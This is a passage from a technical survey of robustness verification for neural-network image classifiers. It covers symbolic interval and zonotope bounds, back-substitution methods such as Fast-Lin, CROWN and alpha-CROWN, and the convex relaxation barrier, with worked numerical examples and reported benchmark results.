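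Wang and colleagues report that their relaxation removed on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals did. On three fully connected MNIST networks, its output intervals were a little under half as wide as those from plain interval propagation. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the relaxation alone left 2 of 100 images undecided when pixels could change by 2 grey levels, 58 at 5 levels and all 100 at 10. Splitting unstable ReLUs into cases reduced the number undecided at 5 grey levels from 58 to 12.

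The two lines need not be parallel. For an unstable ReLU, 0 and z are both valid lower bounds. In the variant where r₃ has a plus sign, the lower bound 0 would give the exact minimum. Methods that work backwards from the margin can choose a lower line for each neuron.

### Max pooling

For max pooling, Yang and colleagues check whether one value in a block has a lower bound above the upper bounds of all the others. If so, the output takes that value's expression. Otherwise, they introduce a new variable with the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound in the block.

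This comparison can miss a value that is always the largest. Suppose a pooling layer took the larger of r₁ and r₂ in the running example. Their intervals, [0.5, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.5], touch at 0.5, so the rule would introduce a fresh variable. But r₁ − r₂ = p₁ − p₃, which is at least 0.2. A verifier that bounded this difference symbolically could keep the expression for r₁.

A zonotope can give tighter bounds even when no value is always the largest. Yang and colleagues consider x₁ = 2 + e₁ + e₂ and x₂ = 2 + e₁ − e₂, each of which ranges over [0, 4]. A fresh variable for their maximum also gets the range [0, 4], but the maximum equals 2 + e₁ + |e₂|, which is never below 1. A zonotope preserves the relation between x₁ and x₂ and gives the correct range, [1, 4].

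### A theorem and its scope

Symbolic expressions can be added to any underlying way of bounding neurons. Yang and colleagues write Box for intervals and Zono for zonotopes, and SymBox and SymZono for the same two methods with symbolic expressions added. Their main theorem compares them on a box of inputs:

- On a fully connected ReLU network, SymBox is more precise than Zono.
- On a fully connected ReLU network, SymBox and SymZono give the same bounds.
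- On some convolutional networks, SymZono is strictly more precise than SymBox.

The third part depends on max pooling, and its proof is the example with x₁ and x₂. Convolution is an affine map, so the first two parts also apply to convolutional networks whose only non-linear layers are ReLUs.

Their proof compares the methods one ReLU at a time. SymBox loses nothing at affine layers or stable ReLUs, so any difference must arise at unstable ones. The proof assumes that a zonotope represents the output of an unstable ReLU as a plain interval from 0 to u. If so, the zonotope keeps no relation that SymBox has discarded.

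The theorem does not extend to DeepZ, which does not satisfy this assumption. The four-pixel network is a counterexample, since it has only affine layers and ReLUs and its input region is a box, yet SymBox gives −0.05 where DeepZ gives 0.05. With the sign of r₃ changed, SymBox gives 0.15 and DeepZ gives 0.05, so neither method is always better.

The 2019 paper states the theorem for zonotopes in general. The journal version, *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation* by Yang, Li and colleagues, limits it to the zonotopes in Apron, a software library for program analysis. Its experiments add a second implementation, from the ELINA library, which also uses a join at ReLUs instead of the DeepZ rule. The paper's advice to prefer SymBox to SymZono on fully connected networks is sound for these implementations, since SymBox gives the same bounds in less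 time, but it is not a reason to prefer SymBox to DeepZ.

### Results on convolutional networks

The experiments use an unusual input region, in which a pixel whose original value is at least 1 − δ may brighten up to 1 and every other pixel stays fixed. With δ = 0.6, pixels at 0.4 or above may brighten, but the black background of a digit cannot change. In the four-pixel example with δ = 0.1, only p₁ could change, and the smallest margin would be 0.25 instead of 0.15.

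This region is a small part of the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ. Robustness over the whole ball would be impossible to prove at δ = 0.6, because every image lies within 0.5 of the uniformly grey image, and a classifier gives that image only one label. The journal version calls the property brightness robustness and notes that the region is not an ℓ∞ ball. It also gives radii for true ℓ∞ balls on two fully connected networks. SymBox verified δ = 0.6 for one picture on the smaller network and δ = 0.3 on the larger, but the ℓ∞ radii that symbolic propagation could prove for three inputs were only 0.018 to 0.037 on the smaller network and 0.004 to 0.008 on the larger.

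Yang and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network with 12,412 hidden neurons and two max-pooling layers. Each measurement below comes from a single, different image.

| Method | Bounds on the score for digit 7, δ = 0.6 | ReLUs undecided at δ = 0.1 | ReLUs undecided at δ = 0.6 | Largest δ verified | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −527 to 463 | 186 | 1,132 | none | 39 min |
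| Zono | −206 to 167 | 41 | 626 | 0.2 | 112 min |
| SymBox | −254 to 213 | 39 | 753 | 0.2 | 85 min |
| SymZono | −95 to 65 | 36 | 535 | 0.3 | 143 min |

Planet timed out, with a limit of one hour per run in the 2019 paper and eight hours in the journal version. The running times in the table are probably totals over several values of δ, since most exceed the one-hour limit.

Adding expressions to intervals more than halved the width of the score bounds and made verification possible at δ = 0.2, but roughly doubled the running time. Zono's score bounds were still narrower than SymBox's here, which does not contradict the theorem because the network has max pooling. The order also varies between pictures. Averaged over three pictures and six values of δ in the journal version, SymBox's output intervals were 21.8% as wide as Box's, Zono's were 24.2%, and SymZono's were 7.6%. Without Planet's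 results, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining width is error and how much is real variation in the scores.

The journal version adds a larger convolutional network with 89,572 neurons and no max pooling. On this network, SymBox's output intervals were 1.1% as wide as Box's. At δ = 0.1, SymBox left 382 ReLUs undecided, compared with 3,779 for Box. SymBox verified one picture at δ = 0.3 in about 29 hours, while Box could not verify robustness at any tested value of δ. All the zonotope methods ran out of memory on a 16 GB machine. The larger gain over Box is consistent with max pooling being SymBox's weak point, but the two networks differ in other ways too.

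Most of these results come from only three images. Yang and colleagues also tested the smallest fully connected network on 1,000 random test images and found similar averages. They then tried AI2's method for improving precision, which represents the reachable set with up to 32 zonotopes. On the same network, this method with Apron zonotopes gave output intervals about 21% as wide as Box's, compared with 9.7% for SymBox, and took roughly 32 times as much time and memory as a single zonotope.

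Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on full ℓ∞ balls, using the first 100 test images and networks trained with DiffAI to be certifiable by interval-like bounds. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. On a network with 34,688 units, it proved 97% at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 units, it proved 50% at ε = 0.006. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, who used a different input region and did not train their networks for certification.

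### Helping an exact solver

Pre-activation bounds can also save work in a complete verifier. A solver such as Reluplex considers the active and inactive states of a ReLU as separate cases. If the bounds rule out one state, the solver can skip it without losing completeness.

Yang and colleagues computed bounds with SymBox and gave them to Reluplex. They tested this on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with five input points and five radii per point. Computing the bounds took less than a second per case. The total solving time fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours. In one case, it fell from 6,513 seconds to 141.

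The 2019 paper mentions one slowdown, from 39 to 45 seconds, and the journal version adds another, from 5 to 7. More seriously, Reluplex alone reported a counterexample in one case where Reluplex with the bounds reported that none existed. The journal version suggests a floating-point error as the cause.

### When to carry expressions forward

Forward propagation takes more computation as the number of input dimensions grows. An expression over an MNIST image can have 784 pixel coefficients and a constant, so propagating full expressions through an affine layer takes about as much arithmetic as 785 ordinary passes, compared with two for intervals. Expressions are short in the early convolutional layers because each neuron depends on a small patch of the image, but they lengthen as the patches widen with depth, and a fully connected layer combines all the patches.

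Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable or noise term, which makes the expressions longer. Singh and colleagues found that this made DeepZ slower as ε grew. ReluVal and Neurify avoid the growth by keeping two expressions written only in terms of the original inputs, but they lose cancellations like the one in a − b.

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so full expressions start with only six numbers. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) presents DPNeurifyFV, a verifier designed for such networks. It combines Neurify-style propagation with a limited number of fresh variables and repeatedly splits the input box. In the ACAS Xu tests, it could introduce at most 20 fresh variables and replace at most half of the unstable ReLUs in a layer with them.

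DPNeurifyFV was significantly faster than nnenum, the tool with the best ACAS Xu score in the 2021 verification competition. Without the fresh variables, it was significantly slower than nnenum, and no other change made as much difference. Having few inputs helps here because it keeps the expressions short and makes splitting the input box practical.

The size of a forward expression depends on the number of input quantities that vary independently, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. In the 2026 radio-signal study by Le and colleagues, for example, two shared numbers described the rotation of every received symbol. When the received symbols depend linearly on these two numbers, forward expressions need only two coefficients and a constant before the first unstable ReLU. An ℓ∞ ball around an image doesn't allow this reduction, because every pixel can vary independently.

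## Substituting linear bounds back to the input

Back-substitution starts by writing the quantity to be bounded, such as a margin, in terms of the last hidden layer. The verifier then replaces that layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before it, and repeats this until only pixels remain. It chooses each neuron's bounds when the neuron's coefficient in the margin is already known, whereas forward propagation fixes them before reaching the layers that use the neuron.

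*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, a version of this substitution for fully connected ReLU networks. Later that year, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised it as CROWN. DeepPoly, which the ETH Zurich group that developed DeepZ published in 2019, uses the same substitution.

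### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The upper line is the one from Neurify's rule. It joins the two endpoints of the graph of max(0, z), which bends upwards at zero and so never rises above the line:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower line, max(0, z) is at least 0 and at least z, so it is at least any weighted average of the two:

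max(0, z) ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

The two lines together form a linear relaxation of the ReLU. Stable ReLUs don't need one.

To bound an expression from below, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each one with a negative coefficient with its upper line. For an upper bound, it does the reverse.

In the four-pixel example, z₃ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so r₃ is at most 0.5z₃ + 0.1. The margin −r₁ + r₂ − r₃ + 0.75 contains r₃ with coefficient −1, so the upper line applies. The other two ReLUs are active, which gives

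m ≥ −z₁ + z₂ − 0.5z₃ + 0.65.

Replacing each z with its convolution gives

m ≥ −p₁ + 0.5p₃ − 0.5p₄ + 1.15.

The closed form for purely affine networks gives the minimum of the linear bound over the box. The bound equals 0.25 at the given image and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2, so the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.1 · 2 = 0.05. This is positive, so the image is certified. If the verifier trims the box to valid pixel values, it instead sets each pixel to whichever end of its trimmed range makes the bound smaller.

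DeepZ also gave 0.05, and it computes the same bounds as Fast-Lin on any ReLU network. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, λ = u/(u − l), so it treats each unstable ReLU as λz + t, where t can be anything from 0 to −λl. DeepZ represents the same t with a noise term. Both methods minimise over the pixels and every t independently, which is why their bounds match, but Fast-Lin does not have to carry the noise terms forward.

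The method also works for other activation functions that fit between two straight lines. For the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, CROWN uses chords and tangents of the curve as these lines. Zhang and colleagues report that this takes about 20% longer than with ReLU.

### The full algorithm

Let layer k compute Z(k) = W(k)·R(k−1) + b(k) and then R(k) = ReLU(Z(k)), where R(0) is the image. Suppose the verifier has a lower bound of the form a·R(k) + c, where a is a list of coefficients. One step of back-substitution goes as follows:

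1. Replace each ReLU output in R(k) with a line in its input. Use the lower line where the coefficient in a is positive and the upper line where it is negative. An active ReLU becomes its input, and an inactive one becomes 0.
2. Replace Z(k) with W(k)·R(k−1) + b(k) and collect terms. The result is a new list of coefficients on R(k−1) and a new constant.

After the step for the first layer, the coefficients apply to the pixels and the closed form finishes the calculation.

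The lines depend on l and u for every unstable ReLU, so the verifier needs pre-activation bounds before it can bound the margin. Weng and colleagues obtain them with the same procedure, one layer at a time:

1. Compute l and u for the first hidden layer directly from the input box. These are exact.
2. For each neuron in the second hidden layer, start from its own weights, substitute back through the first layer, and minimise and maximise over the box. Use the results to draw the lines for the second layer's ReLUs.
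3. Do the same for each deeper hidden layer, substituting all the way back to the pixels every time.
4. For each rival class, start from the correct class's last-layer weights minus the rival's, substitute back and minimise.
5. Return "robust" if every minimum is positive, and "unknown" otherwise.

The procedure is sound because each replacement can only lower a lower bound or raise an upper one. A layer's lines are valid if its pre-activation bounds are valid, and those bounds depend only on lines in earlier layers.

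Fast-Lin finds the largest radius it can certify by repeating the whole procedure in a binary search over ε. A formula would be hard to derive because changing ε also moves the lines. In the four-pixel example, p₁ reaches its maximum valid value of 1 at ε = 0.1. Beyond that, the bound becomes 0.25 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.125, where the search ends.

### Why the substitution has to reach the input

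The four-pixel network has only one hidden layer, so it can't show how back-substitution improves on forward expressions. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two. Its inputs v₁ and v₂ range from −1 to 1, and it has no biases:

- g₁ = v₁ + v₂ and g₂ = v₁ − v₂, followed by ReLUs with outputs h₁ and h₂
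- q₁ = h₁ + h₂ and q₂ = h₁ − h₂, followed by ReLUs with outputs t₁ and t₂
- one of the outputs is y = −t₁ − t₂

Both g₁ and g₂ range from −2 to 2, so their ReLUs are unstable with upper lines 0.5g₁ + 1 and 0.5g₂ + 1. Substituting back from the second layer places q₁ between 0 and 3 and q₂ between −2 and 2. The first ReLU in that layer is therefore active, and t₂ is at most 0.5q₂ + 1. The lower bound on y develops as follows:

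- y ≥ −q₁ − 0.5q₂ − 1
- y ≥ −1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 1
- y ≥ −0.75g₁ − 0.25g₂ − 3
- y ≥ −v₁ − 0.5v₂ − 3

The last expression has a minimum of −4.5. Stopping at any earlier line and inserting the numerical bounds gives a looser lower bound of −5. Forward symbolic expressions also give −5, and plain intervals give −6. The true minimum is −4, which occurs when both inputs are 1.

Forward propagation loses precision at h₂ because the output combines two expressions that use different lines for this neuron. Since h₂ raises q₁ and lowers q₂, the upper expression for q₁ uses the upper line for h₂, and the upper expression for q₂ uses the lower line. Back-substitution adds the two coefficients of h₂, −1 and 0.5, before picking one line for the total of −0.5. If a network's margin were y + 4.75, back-substitution would prove it positive, but forward propagation would not.

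### Choosing the slope of the lower line

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower bound, so the choice affects only precision. CROWN's adaptive rule sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is ((1 − α)u² + αl²)/2. DeepPoly also sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area.

Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with Fast-Lin's parallel lines on 100 MNIST images, using a fully connected network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. The average certified ℓ∞ radius rose 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. Running time roughly doubled in both cases. Parallel lines give a neuron's upper and lower bounds the same pixel coefficients, so one substitution produces both, whereas lines with different slopes require a separate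 substitution for each bound.

As with DeepZ's parallelogram, a small area does not guarantee a good bound on the margin, because the area ignores how the rest of the network uses the neuron. In the variant of the four-pixel example where r₃ has a plus sign, the lower line applies and the bound is

0.15 − 0.2α.

The best choice is α = 0, which gives the true minimum of 0.15. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.05. Since u and |l| are equal here, every slope gives a relaxation with the same area, and CROWN's rule sets α to 1. The bound is then −0.05, so the verifier returns "unknown" for a robust image. The same failure can occur without a tie. If p₄ were 0.51 instead of 0.5, α = 1 would give the smallest area and a bound of −0.04, while the true minimum would still be 0.15.

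The best slope can be different in other networks. A residual connection can produce an expression such as r₃ − z₃, which is never negative. With α = 1 the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, whereas α = 0 gives −0.2. For r₃ − 0.5z₃ the best slope is 0.5. A fixed rule based only on l and u cannot give the best slope in all these cases, because l and u are the same in each.

α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The final bound is a function of the slopes, and its gradient shows how to change each one to raise the bound. After each step the verifier moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the variant with a plus sign, the gradient is −0.2. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 2, the first step lowers α to 0.6 and raises the bound from −0.05 to 0.03, which already proves robustness. The search can stop at any point because the bound is sound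 for every permitted slope.

In a deep network, the slopes in early layers also affect the pre-activation bounds of later layers. Tighter bounds can prove more ReLUs stable and bring the upper and lower lines closer together for the rest. α-CROWN can therefore optimise the slopes for the bounds on hidden neurons as well as on the margins, and can use different slopes at the same ReLU for different bounds. Each gradient step requires another back-substitution, so the optimisation takes many times the computation of a single pass. Relaxing each ReLU separately still limits how tight the bounds can be, whatever slopes are chosen. β-CROWN extends the optimisation to the cases that branch and bound creates.

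Back-substitution with fixed slopes can give looser bounds than interval propagation. With α = 1, the lower bound on r₃ alone is −0.2, whereas the interval rule gives 0. Both methods are sound, so a verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

### Convolutions, residual connections and max pooling

To substitute through a convolution, the verifier multiplies the coefficients by the convolution's matrix. It can avoid building the matrix by spreading each coefficient over the inputs that the filter reads. In the four-pixel example, the coefficients on z₁, z₂ and z₃ are −1, 1 and −0.5. The kernel (1, 1) adds each one to the coefficients of two neighbouring pixels, so the four pixels get coefficients of −1, 0, 0.5 and −0.5. Neural-network software uses the same operation, a transposed convolution, to compute gradients during training.

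Bounding a whole convolutional layer requires one such expression for every neuron. *CNN-Cert* shows that the expressions keep the form of a convolution at every step back to the image. The filters differ between positions, though, because each ReLU has its own pre-activation bounds and so its own bounding lines. The filters also grow with each layer they are carried back through. If the network's filters are 3 × 3 with a stride of 1, the resulting filters are 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 2d + 1 after d.

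At a residual connection, the verifier propagates the coefficients back through both branches and adds the two sets where the branches split, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. For batch normalisation, it only multiplies each coefficient by the layer's scale and adds to the constant.

Max pooling needs its own linear bounds. Any value in the block is a valid lower bound on the maximum, and so is any weighted average of the values. For the upper bound, CNN-Cert first discards values that can never be the largest and then uses

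max ≤ γ + Σᵢ (uᵢ − γ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where xᵢ is a value in the block, lᵢ and uᵢ are its limits, and γ is a number between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. For two values between 0 and 1, γ is 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. This is exact when one value is 1 and the other is 0, but it gives 1.5 when both are 1.

CNN-Cert's measurements suggest that max pooling makes the bounds much looser. On a LeNet-style MNIST network (LeNet is an early convolutional design), the average certified radius was 0.0120, which is 7% of the average change an attack needed, 0.1705. For a version without pooling, the radius was 0.0273, or 22% of the 0.1240 an attack needed. The networks have different weights, so pooling may not account for the entire difference.

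### Time and memory

Almost all the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds, because every hidden neuron needs its own substitution back to the pixels. Once these bounds are available, bounding nine margins takes at most about as much arithmetic as a few dozen ordinary passes through the network. For a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total time of order m²n³, compared with mn² for an ordinary pass. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this is several thousand times the arithmetic of one pass.

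A verifier can avoid most of this work by computing the pre-activation bounds with intervals and substituting back only from the margins, as the training method CROWN-IBP does, but the lines are then looser. Verifiers can also skip stable neurons, since exact values of l and u don't matter for a ReLU that is always active or always inactive.

Convolution reduces the work of substitution because the expressions cover only small patches at first. For images r pixels wide and filters k pixels wide, with n filters in each of m layers, CNN-Cert's running time is of order r²m⁶k⁴n³. Treating the same network as fully connected takes time of order r⁶m²n³. The ratio of the second time to the first is (r/(mk))⁴, so the advantage shrinks quickly with depth. The product mk is roughly the width of the patch that a neuron in the last layer depends on, so the convolutional form saves little time once that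 patch covers the whole image.

The timings of *CNN-Cert* follow this pattern. On two-layer MNIST networks with five filters per layer, it was about 25 times as fast as a sparse-matrix version of Fast-Lin, but with eight layers it was only 1.2 times as fast. With eight layers of 20 filters, it was slower than the sparse version and took about seven minutes per image.

Memory also grows with the square of the layer size if the verifier stores every coefficient between two layers. A layer with 28 × 28 positions and 20 filters has 15,680 neurons. Two such layers have 246 million coefficients between them, which take about 1 gigabyte in single precision. ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network for photographs, has layers with 200,704 neurons, and storing the coefficients between two of these layers would take about 160 gigabytes. Processing neurons in batches keeps memory within limits but does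 not reduce the arithmetic.

Two widely used tools make back-substitution practical on larger networks. GPUPoly runs the DeepPoly algorithm on a GPU and exploits the zeros that convolution leaves in the coefficients. auto_LiRPA is a library that automatically applies the substitution rules to any network described as a graph of operations, including those with branches and residual connections. The α,β-CROWN verifier is built on auto_LiRPA.

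### What the early comparisons found

Weng and colleagues could compare Fast-Lin with exact answers only on very small networks. On an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0309, while the exact solver Reluplex found the nearest adversarial example at an average distance of 0.0777. With three layers, the figures were 0.0229 and 0.0682. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

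The same experiment included a method that solves linear programs for every neuron, which lets it use both lower lines, 0 and z, at once. Its results, 0.0319 and 0.0246, were only slightly better than Fast-Lin's. Most of the remaining gap on these networks therefore comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, not from a poor choice of slope.

CNN-Cert extended the comparison to convolutional networks in 2019. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii and times per image for networks without pooling. "Attack" is the average change an attack needed to succeed.

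| Network | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert radius | Fast-Lin radius | Attack | CNN-Cert time | Fast-Lin time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 8,680 | 0.0491 | 0.0406 | 0.1488 | 2.3 s | 9.0 s |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 14,560 | 0.0237 | 0.0203 | 0.1641 | 13.7 s | 45.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 19,100 | 0.0042 | 0.0036 | 0.0229 | 15.1 s | 78.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 10 filters | 29,360 | 0.0042 | 0.0037 | 0.0172 | 20.9 s | 169.3 s |

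The larger radii come from the adaptive slopes, since CNN-Cert and CROWN produce the same certificates when they use the same lines. The treatment of convolution saves time but does not enlarge the radii. On the first network in the table, CNN-Cert was also 366 times as fast as a method based on linear programming, which took 853 seconds and certified a radius of 0.0456.

Most of these averages come from only ten images, and each radius applies to one randomly chosen rival class, whereas a robustness certificate has to cover every rival class. The certified radii are several times smaller than the attack distances, and the gap widens with depth. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per image and certified an average radius of 0.0003. None of these networks had been trained to be easy to certify.

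### Shortening the substitution

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for back-substitution without changing the relaxation. In 2025 Kouvaros and colleagues introduced a way to stop many substitutions early. Their verifier first quickly computes forward expressions for every layer. While substituting back from a hidden neuron, it pauses at intermediate layers and inserts these expressions to get a quick lower bound. If the bound is non-negative, the ReLU is always active and the verifier can stop substituting for that neuron. The final bounds stay the same because an active ReLU doesn't need a relaxation.

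In the two-layer example, suppose another neuron computes t₁ + t₂ and feeds a further ReLU. Both t₁ and t₂ have a forward lower bound of 0, so their sum can't be negative. The verifier can drop this neuron at the first step and continue only with −t₁ − t₂.

The check takes time, so the verifier first estimates whether it will save enough time to be worthwhile. With this estimate, the method reduced the running time for 50 test cases on ResNet18 by 39%, from 11,643 to 7,152 seconds, for brightness changes of size 0.00001. Checking at every step saved only 5%. On the larger ResNet34, the method with the estimate saved 35%. In a complete verifier that also splits the problem into cases, it saved about a quarter of the time on ResNet18 at the same perturbation size.

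The method can drop fewer ReLUs when perturbations are larger. At a brightness change of 0.01, it reduced the running time on ResNet18 by only 2%, and the verifier proved none of the 50 cases. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it increased the running time by up to 18%.

All these tests used perturbations with few dimensions. A single number controls a change in brightness, and a few coefficients describe a bias field, which is a smooth variation in lighting across the image. Each check takes more computation as the number of inputs grows, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. Kouvaros and colleagues expect the method to work best for low-dimensional changes, and their results don't show whether it saves time on the ℓ∞ ball.

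### Bounds for changes to a few pixels

Back-substitution can handle other sets of allowed images by changing only the last step, in which the verifier minimises a linear function of the pixels. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) considers an attacker who may change at most t pixels, each to any valid value. Any box that contains all these images also allows every pixel to change at once, and almost no classifier is robust over it.

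The method computes how much each pixel could lower the linear function on its own, then adds up the t largest reductions, where t is the number of pixels the attacker may change. This gives the function's exact minimum. Suppose four pixels could lower the function by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attacker may change two. The exact reduction is 0.8, whereas the box, which lets all four pixels change, gives 1.2.

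They also study a polytope, a shape with flat sides, that resembles an ℓ1 ball and contains all the allowed images. It gives a reduction of t times the largest single reduction, or 1.0 in this example. As the number of pixels grows, the polytope's volume becomes almost equal to that of the smallest convex set containing the allowed images, but its bounds remain looser.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their rule to GPUPoly, which a complete verifier called CoVerD runs repeatedly to check robustness against few-pixel attacks. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the new rule made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The benchmarks include convolutional classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

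### Verifying a private network on a private image

Back-substitution normally requires access to both the weights and the image. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets a model owner and a data owner compute a margin bound together without revealing the weights or the image. Each owner holds random-looking shares of the numbers, and only the data owner learns the final bound.

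Choosing the upper and lower lines is difficult here because the choice depends on signs that both parties must keep hidden. SecureCROWN instead uses arithmetic that follows the same steps whatever the signs are. Like Fast-Lin, it uses parallel lines, so one set of coefficients serves both bounds. Rounding errors are also a problem because they build up over the layers and can turn a slightly negative bound positive. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the protocol took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, and its results matched those of ordinary verification. The current protocol covers only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes that both parties follow it honestly.

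## Finding where precision is lost, and the limits of tighter relaxations

A one-pass verifier returns "unknown" either because the image is not robust or because its bounds are too loose. A few quick checks usually show which cause is more likely and in which layers the bounds became loose.

### Diagnosing an "unknown" result

The first check is an attack, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the image by a small step to lower the margin and moves any pixel that leaves the box back to its edge. If the margin reaches zero, the image is a counterexample. Otherwise, the lowest margin found is an upper limit on the true minimum, so the verifier's bound is too low by at most the difference between that margin and the bound. In the four-pixel example, an attack can reach a margin of 0.15, while intervals give −0.25, so the error is at most 0.4. If the lowest margin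 found is very close to zero, a tighter relaxation will probably fail too.

The next step is to count the unstable ReLUs in each layer. A sharp rise in the count shows where precision starts to drop, although some of these ReLUs may be counted as unstable only because their bounds are loose.

To find out which ReLUs really are unstable, we can run the network on many images from the box and record the smallest and largest input to each ReLU. This sampled range lies inside the true range, which lies inside the computed bounds. If the samples include both signs, no sound bound can prove the ReLU stable. If every sample is positive but the computed lower bound is negative, a tighter bound might prove it stable.

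Random images make the ranges look narrower than they are, though. Suppose a neuron reads 784 pixels with weights of equal size w. The true radius of its range is 784wε, but if the pixel changes are independent and uniformly random, the standard deviation of its value is only about 16wε, or 2% of the radius. An attack that follows the gradient to push the neuron's value up or down gets much closer to the ends of the range.

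Finally, we can use a tighter method to recompute the bounds of the early layers, which affect all the later ones, and see how much the margin bound improves.

### Separating the losses

A bound can lose precision because the method ignores dependencies between neurons, because the lines enclosing a ReLU leave a gap, or because loose pre-activation bounds widen that gap. In the four-pixel example, back-substitution recovers 0.3 of the 0.4 that intervals lose, and the remaining 0.1 comes from the gap at r₃. The pre-activation bounds in this example are exact because the network has only one hidden layer.

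Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a small network in which all three losses occur. Its inputs are x₁, between −2 and 2, and x₂, between −1 and 3:

- e₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and e₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂, followed by ReLUs with outputs d₁ and d₂
- a = 4d₁ − 2d₂ and b = 2d₁ + d₂, followed by ReLUs
- the output is y = −2·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

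The true minimum of y is −33. We can calculate how close each method comes, using a lower slope of 0 when substituting back from y:

| Method | Bounds on a | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | −36 to 28 | −56 |
| Back-substitution with interval bounds on a | −36 to 28 | −42.0 |
| Back-substitution with tighter bounds on a | −36 to 24.5 | −37.8 |
| Back-substitution with the exact range of a | −36 to 22 | −34.6 |

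Interval propagation combines the largest a with the smallest b, even though the first requires d₁ = 7 and the second requires d₁ = 0. Back-substitution avoids this and tightens the bound by 14. Another 7.4 of the lost precision comes from the loose upper bound on a, because raising u from 22 to 28 lifts the upper line over nearly the whole range. The last 1.6 comes from the gap between the ReLUs and the lines that bound them.

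A verifier doesn't normally know the exact range of a, but it can soundly get part of the improvement by bounding a itself with back-substitution. With a lower slope of about 0.29 at d₂, this gives the limit of 24.5. With a lower slope of 0, the limit would still be 28.

### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

Back-substitution uses only one lower line for each ReLU. The triangle relaxation keeps both of the natural ones, together with the upper line:

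r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, meaning the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

The verifier can now write the whole problem as a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the pixels and the values of all the neurons. The constraints are the input box, an equation for every affine layer and stable ReLU, and three inequalities for every unstable ReLU. A solver finds the smallest margin these constraints allow.

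In the four-pixel example, the program minimises −p₁ + p₃ − r₃ + 0.75 over the box, subject to z₃ = p₃ + p₄ − 1, r₃ ≥ 0, r₃ ≥ z₃ and r₃ ≤ 0.5z₃ + 0.1. Its solution is p₁ = 1, p₃ = 0.4, p₄ = 0.6 and r₃ = 0.1, with a margin of 0.05. The network computes r₃ = 0 from these pixels, so the real margin there is 0.15.

No convex relaxation that relates r₃ only to z₃ can give a bound above 0.05. The points (−0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set containing the graph also contains their midpoint, (0, 0.1), which is the point the solver found. DeepZ, Neurify and back-substitution had therefore already reached the best bound that such a relaxation can give for this example.

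### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no verifier that relaxes one neuron at a time can give tighter bounds than the triangle program when every pre-activation bound also comes from such a program. This limit applies to intervals, DeepZ, Neurify, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly. It also applies to α-CROWN, which changes only the slopes of the lower lines.

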